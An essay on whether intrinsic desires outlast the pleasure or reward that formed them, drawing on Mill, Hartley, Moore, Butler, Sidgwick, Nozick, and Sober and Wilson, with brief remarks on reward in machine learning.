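# Intrinsic desire and pleasure: whether goals persist after the reward for acting has ceased

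## The question and the terms it needs

People often begin an activity for the pleasure or reward it brings and carry on after that has gone. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about why. John Stuart Mill thought that willing can become a habit. He used this to explain the moral hero, who perseveres although doing right brings far less satisfaction than suffering, and people who keep up a harmful excess after it has stopped giving them pleasure. Others suspect that some pleasure must remain, perhaps one that is hard to see. The dispute is about whether an intrinsic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake, can outlast the reward that first produced it. Researchers who train machines by reward now face a version of the same question.

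A pianist might have practised as a child because her parents and her teacher praised her. Now she is fifty, the teacher is dead, and she gives no concerts, but she still practises for an hour every evening with no audience. She might want to play well for its own sake. She might want the enjoyment of playing, which replaced the enjoyment of praise without her noticing. She might still be playing for imagined applause. Or she might want nothing in particular and play out of habit. Someone who only heard her practise could not tell which of these explanations was true.

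### Desire, pleasure and reward

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is the action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. If the pianist wants to play well, she will do what she believes will help, such as calling a tuner when the piano goes flat or borrowing a friend's piano while her own is away for repair. A habit, as experimental psychologists use the word, is a response that a situation triggers whatever the present value of its outcome. A habit of sitting down to play at eight would not lead her to borrow a friend's piano. Her continued playing therefore does not settle whether she still has a desire, and one has to see what she does when something gets in the way.

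Some philosophers think that no disposition to act, however flexible, is enough for desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025) retells Warren Quinn's case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds, without pleasure and without being able to give a reason. It seems odd to say that Radioman desires to turn on radios, and one natural response is to include pleasure in the definition of desire. That definition may be right, but it would settle the question about the pianist before her case had been examined, so the action-based definition is a better starting point.

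In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) defines an instrumental desire as one that an agent has only because she believes that satisfying it will promote the satisfaction of some other desire. He calls every other desire ultimate, which is another word for intrinsic. Practice can promote what the pianist wants by causing it, as when practice leads to applause, or by being part of it, as an hour at the keyboard is part of living as a musician. An intrinsic desire would survive the loss of any belief that satisfying it promotes another desire. Garson adds that an instrumental desire can become intrinsic, as may have happened to the pianist.

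There may also have been no conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a desire as intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. Its example is a father who wants his child to do well, both for the child's sake and because he would sleep badly otherwise. The pianist at seven could likewise have wanted both the praise and the music. If so, the end of the praise removed one reason to play and left another that had been there from the start.

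Pleasure, in the broad sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pleasure* (2005) adopts, includes all enjoyment, liking, gladness and good mood, "all our feeling good or happy". Philosophers have long disputed whether these have a single feeling in common. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for one in his own experience and could not find it. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure is an episode of experience at all. He held that to do something with pleasure is to do it wholeheartedly, absorbed and undistracted. If pleasure is a feeling, the pianist could in principle lose it and still practise with absorption. On Ryle's view she could not, because to practise with absorption is to enjoy practising, whatever she feels.

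The word "reward" has two technical senses, and neither means pleasure. In psychology, a reward is an outcome that strengthens the behaviour before it. The teacher's "well done" was a reward if it made the girl practise more, even if she felt nothing. Neuroscientists divide reward into parts. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed three: liking (the pleasure of having something), wanting (the pull towards it) and learning, according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure.

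In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to change a system's policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. The algorithm makes actions followed by high numbers more likely. Textbooks usually add that the system's goal is to maximise the total reward. De Font Reaulx's lecture slides describe the reward in this standard model as something that "teaches and is the target". In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner denies that a reward that teaches must also be the target. He argues that if a developer rewards a system for picking up litter, the training builds routines for recognising litter and going after it, and the system need not come to value the number.

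### Three roles for pleasure

The pianist might desire pleasure, and want to practise only because she believes that practising will bring her pleasure or spare her displeasure. (Psychological hedonism is the view that all human desires are ultimately of this kind.) Her desire to practise depends on that belief, so if she became convinced that practising would never again do either, directly or indirectly, she should immediately stop wanting to practise.

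Pleasure could instead sustain a desire for something else. On this view, which Garson calls reinforcement hedonism, people can have intrinsic desires for anything, including another person's welfare, but such a desire lasts only while it is associated with pleasure. The pianist may want the sonata to go well for its own sake. If the pleasure stopped, her desire would fade, and her beliefs about pleasure would play no part in the change. She might later be puzzled that she no longer cared.

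Alternatively, pleasure could be part of desire itself. According to the simple version of this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words it, to desire something is "to be disposed to take pleasure in it seeming" that one has it, and displeasure in it seeming that one does not. The pianist could keep this disposition through a joyless month. If she lost it, she would by definition lose the desire at that moment, and whatever still brought her to the keyboard would be something else. Wayne Davis and Timothy Schroeder object that satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and a cause cannot be the same thing as its effect.

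Alternatively, pleasure may no longer have any of these roles. Decades ago, it may have taught the pianist to want to play well, and her desire may have since continued without it. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge*, a paper on curiosity and knowledge, describes pleasure as a learning device that marks a state as worth pursuing, after which the agent pursues the state and not the pleasure. The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue independently of them. "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional," Allport wrote. If that is true of the pianist, losing the pleasure gives her no reason to stop and sets off no process that would make her stop.

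So it matters when she quits as well as whether she does. Quitting on the day she learns that the pleasure is over suggests a desire for pleasure. If she instead quits gradually over a season, something was maintaining the desire and has stopped.

### Four ways a reward can cease

"The reward has gone" can describe quite different events, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

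The act can stop being pleasant, as when arthritis makes scales painful for a pianist or depression dulls her enjoyment of the music. This change bears most directly on the role of pleasure, but it is also the hardest to confirm. The pianist's own report may not be enough, since there is some evidence that demanding tasks reduce the brain activity people use to monitor how they feel. She may therefore wrongly report feeling nothing while absorbed in a fugue.

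Outside rewards such as money, prizes or praise can end. The pianist's did, but her case shows less than it seems to, because she may have enjoyed playing all along. Allport cites a finding from industrial research that workers who had sped up for special incentives kept the faster pace after the incentives stopped. Their pace had evidently become independent of the incentives, but perhaps not of every reward, since the workers may have come to like the rhythm or to fear the foreman.

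The outcome can lose its value to the agent while it is still on offer. For example, a pianist may stop caring about applause even though it continues. Experimenters create this situation in a rat by letting it eat its fill of a food, then test whether it still presses the lever that used to deliver that food. They call this outcome devaluation. The agent has changed rather than what the action brings, so if the agent persists, it is acting either for something else or from habit.

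Developers can switch a machine's training signal off or change it. If they switch it off, the algorithm stops updating the policy, so the old behaviour continues whether or not the system has a goal of its own. If they keep training but reward something different, the training tends to alter the old behaviour, and how long that behaviour lasts can help show whether the system has such a goal.

### The removal test and three checks on it

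In the removal test, an experimenter takes away the pleasure or reward and watches whether the agent keeps acting. If it does, the action did not depend on what was removed. Most of the evidence on whether goals outlast their rewards comes from some form of this test, though three problems can make its results unreliable.

The agent may not have noticed that the reward has changed. Pober describes a man, Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a boy, buys one decades later with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. Pober uses the case to argue that desire tracks the reward expected rather than the reward received, but it also shows how the removal test can mislead. Homer's pursuit of the bar outlasted his enjoyment of it by years, only because his expectation was out of date, and one bite begins to correct it. Telling the agent about the change may not be enough to correct the expectation.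 Pober notes that in chronic addiction the brain's reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers, even when the addict knows this.

Another reward may have replaced the old one. In Allport's own example, rebukes drove a musician to master his instrument. He no longer plays to answer them, but "he loves his instrument more than anything else in the world". He presumably enjoys playing it, so the example shows a motive that no longer depends on its origin but leaves open whether it depends on pleasure. The new reward can also be less obvious. Garson points out that people take pleasure in merely imagining a desire satisfied, and suggests that this can sustain a desire that is never fulfilled, such as a monk's lifelong desire for sex. The pianist's imaginary hall would sustain her desire in the same way. A critic could explain away any result by supposing a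 hidden pleasure, so the objection has force only when the critic specifies a pleasure that someone can measure or remove.

Or too little time may have passed for unlearning. Psychologists call the decline of a learned response after its reward stops extinction, and it takes a while. In the simplest models of learning, each experience moves the agent's expectation V a fixed fraction α of the way towards the reward r that actually came:

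V(new) = V + α(r − V)

If the reward drops to zero, what remains after n experiences is (1 − α)ⁿ of the original expectation. With α at 0.1, that is 35% after ten sessions, 12% after twenty, and about 1% after forty-four. In this model, the expectation falls with sessions rather than days, so a pianist who stays away from the piano for a year unlearns nothing. An observer who stops watching after ten sessions will see plenty of persistence that is already fading. Allport cites an experiment by W. C. Olson that has this problem. Olson painted rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution, which made them scratch and clean their ears. A month after the start, the ears showed no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making the movements at a very high rate. The experiment did not establish whether they ever stopped.

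Some real pianists have experienced something close to the test. In the 1980s the psychologist Lauren Sosniak interviewed 21 American concert pianists, all under forty and all finalists in major international competitions, about how they had learned. Chmurzyńska's *The optimal piano teacher* summarises what they remembered. Their first teachers, when they were about six, were kind and quick to praise. From about the age of ten they had stricter teachers who gave detailed criticism instead of compliments, and in those same years their practice grew to hours a day. Prizes do not explain the increase, since the pianists did badly in their first competitions more often than well.

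The pupils in Sosniak's study kept playing after the compliments stopped, but other rewards had replaced them. The strict teachers' good opinion was worth having, the pupils could hear themselves improve, and by the end of this period they had begun to think of music as a career. They almost certainly noticed the change of tone, and it lasted for years, so the problem isn't that they were unaware of it or had too little time to respond. Praise may also never have been their main reason for playing, since most had treated the piano as a large toy before they had lessons. And Sosniak chose people who had succeeded, so her interviews left out any child who gave up when the compliments stopped.

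## Mill's account of acts that continue without pleasure

John Stuart Mill (1806–73), the English philosopher, twice explained how someone like the pianist could continue without pleasure to motivate her. The first explanation is in a chapter on free will in *A System of Logic* (1843), and the second is in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argues that happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake. Mill thought he was making the same point both times, but his wording differs on whether a person who continues after the pleasure has gone still desires what she is doing.

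### From pleasure to purpose

In *A System of Logic*, Mill argues that human actions have causes, so anyone who knew a person's character and motives completely could predict what that person would do. He describes how a person's motive for an act changes with repetition to show that expected pleasures and pains are not the only causes.

Suppose a man starts drinking wine because it relaxes him at parties. At first he wants the wine only as a means. (Mill leaves open whether all voluntary acts begin as means to pleasure.) After enough parties he associates wine with feeling at ease, and he wants a glass without thinking about ease. In Mill's words, "the action itself becomes an object of desire". Mill grants the objection that association has made the drinking itself pleasant, so the man is still acting for a pleasure he expects, only a more immediate one. A psychological hedonist could accept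 Mill's account so far.

Mill then makes a claim about habit that a hedonist cannot accept, which is that people who have grown used to willing an act because it is pleasant "at last continue to will it without any reference to its being pleasurable". They carry on even after some change in them or their circumstances has ended the pleasure and "perhaps" their expectation of it. Mill says little about that "perhaps", but whether the expectation has ended matters to the hedonist. A man who still expects to enjoy his wine is like Pober's Homer, whose appetite for Milky Way bars rested on an out-of-date expectation. He is a problem for the hedonist only if he has stopped expecting to enjoy the wine and pours it anyway. Even then, the hedonist could answer that he drinks to quiet a craving, since hedonists think everyone wants freedom from pain as well as pleasure.

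Mill uses this last stage to explain both "habits of hurtful excess", which people keep up after the pleasure has gone, and the perseverance of the moral hero. The hero still has a reward, which he "doubtless receives from the consciousness of well-doing", but it falls far short of making up for what he suffers and gives up. He is therefore a counterexample to the theory that people always pursue the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, but not to Garson's reinforcement hedonism, because the satisfaction he has left might be enough to keep his desire alive. The person with a harmful habit, if Mill describes him correctly, is a counterexample to both theories. Mill offers no evidence about either case beyond what his readers will recognise from life; experiments on compulsive drug-taking and interviews with moral heroes came much later.

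Mill calls what the drinker and the hero have in common a purpose, by which he means a habit of willing. He counts purposes among the causes of action, alongside likings and aversions. Someone with a purpose habitually wills a course of conduct, which can involve many different movements, so a purpose is not a habit in the experimental psychologist's sense. A hero who finds the road blocked looks for another road, and the pianist would borrow a piano if her playing had become a purpose.

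Mill says that people have a "confirmed character" only when their purposes no longer depend on the pleasures and pains from which those purposes grew. He quotes the German poet Novalis, who wrote that a character is "a completely fashioned will". Such a will can stay steady even when the person's capacity for pleasure and pain weakens or changes. Mill also thinks that people can help to shape their own wills. They cannot simply will to be different, but they can put themselves in circumstances that will change them, as their parents and teachers once did for them. Mill says that a person feels morally free when he feels that his habits and temptations "are not his masters, but he theirs". The same process formed the drinker and the hero, but presumably only the hero feels free in this way.

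### The love of money before Mill

Mill took the middle stage, in which association turns a means into something people want for itself, from associationism. This theory holds that ideas which resemble each other, or which people often experience together, come to bring each other to mind and may eventually fuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* reports that Mill traced the theory from Hobbes through Locke and Hartley to his father, James Mill.

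The use of association to explain moral motives owes a good deal to John Gay, a clergyman who published a short essay on virtue in 1731. Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, calls him the first utilitarian. Gay held that when people notice that something promotes their happiness, they "annex pleasure" to it and from then on cannot think of it without the pleasure. The principles they form this way become what Gay called "resting places", where people can stop deliberating without tracing every act back to the happiness it brings. Lustila notes that these associations look like instincts to the person who has them.

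The physician David Hartley heard of Gay's idea and spent about eighteen years working on it. His *Observations on Man, His Frame, His Duty, and His Expectations*, with a preface dated December 1748, uses the love of money as its main example, because nobody could suppose a child was born with it. Children see that money buys treats, that other people value it, and that those who have it get attention and fine clothes. "Ideas exciting desire are thus heaped upon money", until a child will choose a coin over many pleasures he could have immediately. Hartley also observed that most people feel differently about the same sum in gold, in silver and in notes. This is much easier to explain if the desire has attached itself to the look of the money than if people want only what it will buy.

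Hartley thought that the love of money, left alone, would "devour all the particular desires" on which it rests, but that other associations usually hold it back. Young people want particular things badly enough to spend, people learn from experience that riches do not prevent death or disease, and those absorbed in learning or fame feel little avarice. Because old age removes some of these restraints, the love of money should grow as the pleasures that money used to buy become "insipid or unattainable", and Hartley believed that it does.

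Hartley derived disinterested benevolence in the same way. He thought that kindness brings gratitude, esteem and the hope of heaven, and so becomes associated with so much pleasure that a person will endure pain for others with no explicit expectation of reward, "not even of the concomitant pleasure". That pleasure still "engages the agent" to act. Hartley separated the pleasure that moves a person from the pleasure a person aims at, but he did not say that the act could continue without either, as Mill does in his third stage.

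James Mill worked the theory out at length in his *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*. In his introduction to an 1869 edition, his son John Stuart Mill called Hartley's book "little more than a sketch" by comparison (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on Hartley). James Mill, who educated John Stuart himself, also believed that education should form the strongest possible associations between pleasure and whatever benefits everyone, and between pain and whatever harms them.

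### Money and virtue as parts of happiness

Mill also discusses the miser in *Utilitarianism*, where he tries to prove that happiness, which he defines as pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. His evidence for what is desirable is what people desire, so he has to show that they desire nothing else for itself. But he admits that they plainly seem to desire other things in this way. Some people want virtue for its own sake. Others want money, which is in itself no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and want to possess it more than to use it.

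Mill argues that people who desire money or virtue for its own sake desire it as a part of their happiness and no longer as a means to it. The miser who loves money "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy by its mere possession", and failing to get it makes him unhappy. Virtue can become part of a person's happiness in the same way, and Mill wants people to cultivate it as far as they can because it benefits others more than the love of money does. His account rests on the claim that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact", and that nobody can desire anything "except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant".

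The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). If happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, Moore objects, then a coin cannot be part of it. He asks whether Mill will "maintain that those coins themselves are in my mind" as part of a person's pleasant feelings, and compares this to saying that a cab-horse is the same thing as St Paul's Cathedral. In Moore's view, Mill has admitted that people desire something other than pleasure, and hides this by treating a means to an end as part of the end.

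Mill has a partial defence, since in the same passage he calls such things "sources of pleasure". He may have meant only that the miser enjoys having money, apart from any thought of spending it. That enjoyment is a feeling and can be part of happiness in Mill's sense. But if the miser wants the enjoyment, the money is again a means, and Mill was wrong to say that the miser desires it for itself. If the miser wants the money itself, he desires something that is not a pleasure, as Moore said.

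Some commentators avoid the difficulty by taking Mill's "happiness" to mean the flourishing of a person who lives up to an ideal of character, rather than pleasure. Virtue could be part of happiness in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little reason to accept this reading, given how plainly Mill defines the word, and suggests that pleasures might be complex emotions tied to the character of the person who has them.

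Moore himself supplies a better solution, which depends on when the pleasure occurs. When he wants a glass of port, Moore says, the idea of drinking it pleases him now, and this present pleasure helps to cause his desire, but he still desires the port itself. If he desired only pleasure, nothing would direct him to the port rather than to wormwood. Similarly, the thought of a full chest could please the miser, and that pleasure could make him want the gold itself.

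John Skorupski reads Mill in roughly this way in *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). He writes that generous people take pleasure in the prospect of giving, "not in the prospect of ...". On this reading, Mill was never a psychological hedonist in the sense defined earlier, because he thought people could have intrinsic desires for almost anything. But every desire would still require pleasure, so a miser who stopped finding the thought of gold pleasant would stop desiring gold.

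### Whether the two texts agree

That consequence seems to contradict the earlier *Logic*, where Mill writes that people who no longer find any pleasure in an act "still continue to desire the action, and consequently to do it". In *Utilitarianism* he holds that desire without a pleasant idea is impossible, but he evidently saw no conflict. He imagines a critic there who objects that people with fixed purposes carry them out with no thought of pleasure, even when the pains outweigh whatever pleasure is left. Mill replies that he fully admits this and has "stated it elsewhere", almost certainly in the *Logic*.

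Mill can admit this because he now separates will from desire. Desire is a "state of passive sensibility", and will is active. Will starts as an offshoot of desire but may "take root and detach itself from the parent stock", after which habit governs it. So people may will "what we no longer desire for itself". The simplest way to reconcile the books is to suppose that Mill used "desire" loosely in 1843, to cover anything that moves a person to act, and strictly in 1861. The *Logic* offers some support for this, since Mill writes that people continue to "will" the act and then, in the next sentence, that they continue to "desire" it. Skorupski likewise reads Mill as holding that whatever people desire for itself they desire as pleasant, but that not every action comes from a desire. He thinks this puts Mill closer to Kant than to Hume, who held that every action ultimately comes from a desire.

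Another reconciliation takes the word "desire" literally in both books. Mill says in *Utilitarianism* that with a habitual purpose "we often desire it only because we will it". Perhaps the hero's settled purpose makes the idea of going on pleasant to him, though he expects no pleasure from going on. He would then still desire the act, as the *Logic* says, and find the idea of it pleasant, as *Utilitarianism* requires. Moore's distinction between "a pleasant thought" and "the thought of a pleasure" allows for such a case. But this reconciliation does not cover every case, because Mill also says that people sometimes will from habit what they do not desire at all. The first reconciliation covers more cases but requires correcting one word in the *Logic*.

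This is a problem for Mill too. He calls the link between desire and pleasure a question of "fact and experience", to be settled by watching oneself and others, but if he classes every case of persistence without pleasure as will, no such case can count against him. He keeps will out of the proof because people form habits of drinking as readily as habits of doing right, so habitually willing a thing is no evidence that it is good. That is a reasonable ground for not treating the drinker's purpose as evidence of what is desirable, but it does not show that the drinker has no desire. On the action-based definition, a person desires something if he keeps adapting what he does to bring it about, whatever he feels. By that definition, Mill held in both books that an intrinsic desire can outlast its pleasure.

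Mill also thinks it good that people can keep willing an act after it stops giving them pleasure. To strengthen a weak will to do right, he says, one must make the person desire virtue by associating right acts with pleasure and wrong ones with pain. But feelings come and go, and other people need to rely on a person's conduct, so he thinks the will should eventually stop depending on feelings. *Utilitarianism* also distinguishes the hero from the drinker more clearly than the *Logic* does. The drinker's habitual willing may go against his own "deliberate preference", while the hero's carries out an intention that he also holds at other times.

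### The winter of 1826–7

In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill recalls that from the winter of 1821, when he first read the utilitarian reformer Jeremy Bentham, his aim in life was to reform the world, and that he identified his own happiness entirely with this aim. In the autumn of 1826, aged twenty and in "a dull state of nerves", he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realized that he would not. "The end had ceased to charm", and he could not see how the means would ever interest him again.

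For months nothing helped, not even music or his favourite books. He says he had no "real desire for the ends" that his education had fitted him to pursue, and no delight in virtue or the general good. He also had no vanity or ambition. His beliefs had not changed. He was still convinced that caring about mankind was one of the surest sources of happiness, but knowing that a feeling would make him happy "did not give me the feeling".

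Mill still did his daily work, "mechanically, by the mere force of habit", and even wrote and delivered several speeches at his debating society. He spoke there regularly for four years, and this was the only year of which he remembered "next to nothing".

Mill stopped desiring the work when he stopped enjoying it, but he kept doing it. This fits *Utilitarianism* better than the *Logic*, where a person who no longer takes pleasure in an act still desires it. It is not an example of the moral hero's constancy, since Mill describes working because he had been drilled to, not because he had a purpose. By the standard he later set, he did not yet have a confirmed character.

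The way Mill's desire for reform ended is harder to interpret. His heart sank as soon as he realised that success would not make him happy, which is how he would have reacted if he had wanted reform for the sake of his own happiness all along. But he was already unable to enjoy anything when he asked himself whether success would make him happy, and the desire may have been fading for weeks before he noticed.

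Mill blamed his loss of pleasure on his training in analysis. He thought his teachers had relied on praise and blame to attach pleasure to the public good, which made the association artificial. He believed that analysis weakens such associations while strengthening the mind's grasp of real causes and effects. If he was right, an acquired desire can disappear through reflection alone, without the extinction that psychologists study, in which the reward repeatedly fails to arrive. Low mood explains the loss equally well, and it better explains why he also stopped enjoying music, a pleasure he had had since childhood and which owed little to his father's praise.

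The episode has obvious weaknesses as a removal test. The worst of it lasted only about half a year, which may be too short to show whether Mill would eventually have stopped working too. He had other reasons to keep up appearances, since he was a clerk under his father at the East India Company and did not want to hurt him by revealing that his father's plans for his education had failed. He also wrote this account after the *Logic*, when he already had a theory of habit to fit it into.

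Mill's gloom began to lift when he was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. He was moved to tears by the passage in which Marmontel, as a boy, loses his father and resolves to take his place in the family. Little by little Mill enjoyed books and conversation again, and found some excitement in exerting himself "for my opinions, and for the public good". In 1830 he hurried to Paris to meet the leaders of the July Revolution. He still believed that happiness was the goal of life, but he now thought that people reach it only by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others or an art pursued for its own sake.

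Mill had several relapses, some of which lasted many months. They could have shown whether his commitment to reform could by then last without pleasure, but he chiefly recalls a different worry from those periods, that circumstances had formed his character and he could do nothing about it. His answer to that worry became the chapter of the *Logic* in which he describes the moral hero.

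## Whether pleasure is all that anyone desires for itself

A psychological hedonist can say that Mill's moral hero wanted only to feel the satisfaction of doing right and to avoid the guilt of doing wrong. If the hedonist is right, the hero never had a goal that could persist after his pleasures ceased.

Psychological hedonism is the claim that a person intrinsically desires only his own pleasure or freedom from pain. He wants everything else as a means to these, and he can be wrong about what will bring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* gives the example of someone who steps under a shower expecting it to be warm and finds it scalding. He was still seeking pleasure when he stepped in. Hedonists can also allow for weakness of will, since a person may want to do what he thinks will be most pleasant and fail to do it.

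Egoists make the broader claim that all intrinsic desires are self-interested, so they can accept that some people want wealth or fame for its own sake. A single intrinsic desire for wealth would refute the hedonist but not the egoist, while one for a friend's recovery would refute both. Heathwood (2007) observes in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* that psychological hedonism is most naturally read as a claim about how people's minds happen to work, not about what the word "desire" means. Evidence could therefore show that it is false.

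### Hidden pleasures and avoided guilt

Psychological hedonism is attractive partly because it is simple. People pursue money, knowledge, revenge and the good opinion of strangers, and the hedonist explains all these pursuits with one kind of intrinsic desire and beliefs about how to satisfy it. Garson rejects the view but thinks it is the most plausible form of egoism, because it is hard to see why anyone would want power or wealth without believing that having them would feel good.

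Hedonists also have an answer to most apparent exceptions. They can say that a parent who gives up his own comfort for his child may enjoy his good intentions. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may expect a joyful afterlife or a half-second of glory, and a dying man who clings to life despite expecting little but pain may think some pleasure is left. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview by researchers in the field, suggests that a soldier who dives on a grenade may be escaping the guilt and shame of letting others die. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld took this view of love, writing that "the most disinterested love is, after all, but a kind of bargain" (as translated in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, 2009).

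Guilt is a better explanation than the half-second of glory, because guilt can last for decades and a soldier might reasonably prefer to die. But the obvious reason she would feel guilty is that she cares about her comrades, or about her duty to them, and that is the kind of desire the hedonist was trying to explain away. The hedonist has to say instead that her upbringing or training made the thought of abandoning them painful without making her care about them for their own sake. That is possible, but it needs evidence.

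The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks. *Hedonism* points out that someone could claim just as simply that people want only to survive, or only to improve themselves, and then redescribe every case to fit. It also gives the example of someone choosing between wrestling training, which he expects to hurt his knees, and staying at home with a plate of linguine. If he stays at home, the hedonist says he wanted the linguine. If he goes, the hedonist says he would have felt bad about missing training. Since the hedonist can explain either choice, neither is evidence for the theory.

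*Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (Brunero, 2002) describes an argument from *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. They argue that psychologists have not been able to prove that altruism exists, because someone can always invent another internal reward, such as relief from guilt. A hedonistic explanation can be tested if the hedonist names the pleasure or pain beforehand and says what people would do without it. Some hedonistic explanations of helping are this specific, and psychologists have tested them.

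### Butler on where pleasure comes from

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, thought he could refute hedonism without experiments. In a sermon published in 1726, he argued that hedonists have the order of desire and pleasure backwards. Food pleases a hungry man because he wants food, and revenge pleases an angry one because he wants his enemy to suffer. In Butler's words, "there could not be this pleasure" unless the passion and its object already suited each other. He concluded that there must be a desire for something other than pleasure before there can be any pleasure.

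Sober (1992) replies that Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism is a theory of why they want it. Suppose a man wants pleasure, believes eating bread will give him some, and therefore wants bread. He eats it and is pleased. His pleasure came from satisfying a desire for bread, as Butler says, and that desire came from a desire for pleasure, as the hedonist says, so the two claims are compatible.

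A defender of Butler might ask how the man came to believe that bread would please him. If he learned it by eating bread, he had no such belief the first time he ate it, yet on Butler's account he must already have wanted food in order to enjoy it. The hedonist should answer that some pleasures need no prior desire. A warm breeze can please someone who was not hoping for one, and such pleasures could teach a person what to want. This answer works well for bread but less well for praise, because it is hard to see why a compliment would please someone who did not care what other people thought of him. The hedonist has to suppose that people are simply made so that praise feels good.

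Butler's argument therefore removes a common reason for believing hedonism, but does not refute it. People notice that they feel pleased when they get what they want, and conclude that the pleasure is what they wanted. Butler shows that this does not follow, since a person who wanted only the thing itself would also be pleased to get it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two ways of defending the argument against Sober, but finds it valuable because it blocks an inference to hedonism that many people find persuasive.

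### Sidgwick's paradox

Sidgwick's *Pleasure and Desire* (1872) attributes psychological hedonism to Bentham and Mill. Sidgwick is better known for what he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that people who aim at pleasure too single-mindedly get less of it. A man who goes to a party to enjoy himself, and keeps checking whether he is, will probably enjoy it less than a friend who came to talk to people. Mill had drawn the same lesson from his crisis of 1826.

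People may fare badly in this way because they are poor judges of what will please them. Butler's argument suggests another reason. If many pleasures come from getting something one wanted, a person who cares only about pleasure will miss most of them.

But the paradox is compatible with psychological hedonism, because people could desire only pleasure for its own sake even if pursuing it directly made it harder to get. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep keeps himself awake, but he still wants to sleep. A sensible hedonist at the party would turn his attention to the conversation because that is the way to enjoy it.

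Suppose a hedonist takes Mill's advice and spends years working for other people's happiness as the best route to his own. He may only have redirected his attention, in which case he would give up the work if he learned that it would never please him again. Or he may have come to want other people to be happy whether or not it pleases him, in which case psychological hedonism is no longer true of him. The paradox of hedonism gives him a motive to acquire such a desire, but it does not show that anyone succeeds.

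### The experience machine and desires about life after one's death

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. A woman connected to it would believe she was making friends or writing a great novel. Nozick thought people would have reasons to refuse, because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to make a difference in the world. He concluded that "something matters to us in addition to experience".

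Philosophers mostly use the machine to argue about what is good for people, but it also bears on what people want. Someone who wanted only pleasure, and believed that the machine would give her the most, would get in. But people might refuse for reasons other than a desire for contact with reality. They may not really believe that the machine would work, even though Nozick stipulates that it would, or they may fear a power cut. They may just prefer the life they know. To test this last possibility, we can ask people to suppose that they have been in the machine all along and can now leave for an unfamiliar life outside. Anyone who would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it is showing attachment to her present life, not a desire for contact with reality.

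A hedonist can also say that people find the idea of the tank horrible and refuse in order to end that feeling. But Moore's distinction between a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure applies to horrible thoughts too. A woman may refuse because the idea horrifies her without refusing in order to feel less horrified. If that were her aim, she would be giving up a lifetime of bliss for a few minutes' relief, which would be a strange choice for someone who cared only about how she felt.

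The same argument can be made without the experience machine, using the case of a father who must choose between two futures for his estranged daughter. In one, she recovers from an illness and he never hears of it. In the other, she dies and he receives cheerful letters forged in her name for the rest of his life. He will forget having chosen either way. Most fathers would surely say they would choose her recovery, although what people say about an imaginary choice is weak evidence of what they would do.

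People make real choices of a similar kind when they act on desires about what will happen after they die. A man with a few weeks to live spends one of his better afternoons with a lawyer, making sure his sister will get his house. Unless he expects to look on from an afterlife, he will never enjoy her having it. Other people want great works of art to survive them, and Garson's example is a desire that the universe persist forever.

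A desire about what happens after one's death comes close to passing the removal test, because death removes every later pleasure, but a dying man who is leaving his house to his sister still has the pleasure of anticipation. The hedonist will say that he is making the will for peace of mind in his last weeks, which is probably part of the truth. If it were the whole truth, he would care only whether the lawyer was reassuring, not whether the will was valid. In practice these concerns are hard to separate, because he cannot feel reassured by a lawyer he knows is incompetent. The hedonist must also explain why the thought of his sister in the house should calm him at all, and the easiest explanation is that he wants her to have it.

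### An argument from evolution

Sober and Wilson asked instead which kind of motive natural selection was more likely to have given human parents. Human children need years of care, and adults who did not want to provide it would have had few grandchildren, so selection must have made parents want their children to do well. It could have done this by giving them an intrinsic desire for their children's welfare, or by leaving them wanting only pleasure for itself and making them feel good when their children thrived and bad when they did not. A mixture of the two would also refute hedonism.

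Sober and Wilson compare the altruistic and the hedonistic design on three criteria:

1. Availability. Selection can spread a trait only if some ancestors already had it. Both designs use the same equipment of beliefs and desires, so if one was available the other probably was too.
2. Energy cost. A brain should use no more calories to represent the child's being well than to represent its owner's feeling good. Neither design is cheaper to run.
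3. Reliability. An altruistic parent who sees that her child needs help wants to give it. A hedonistic parent must also feel bad, or expect to, and must believe that helping will prevent or relieve the feeling. There is more to go wrong.

Since the altruistic design is more reliable and no worse otherwise, they conclude that selection would probably have favoured it.

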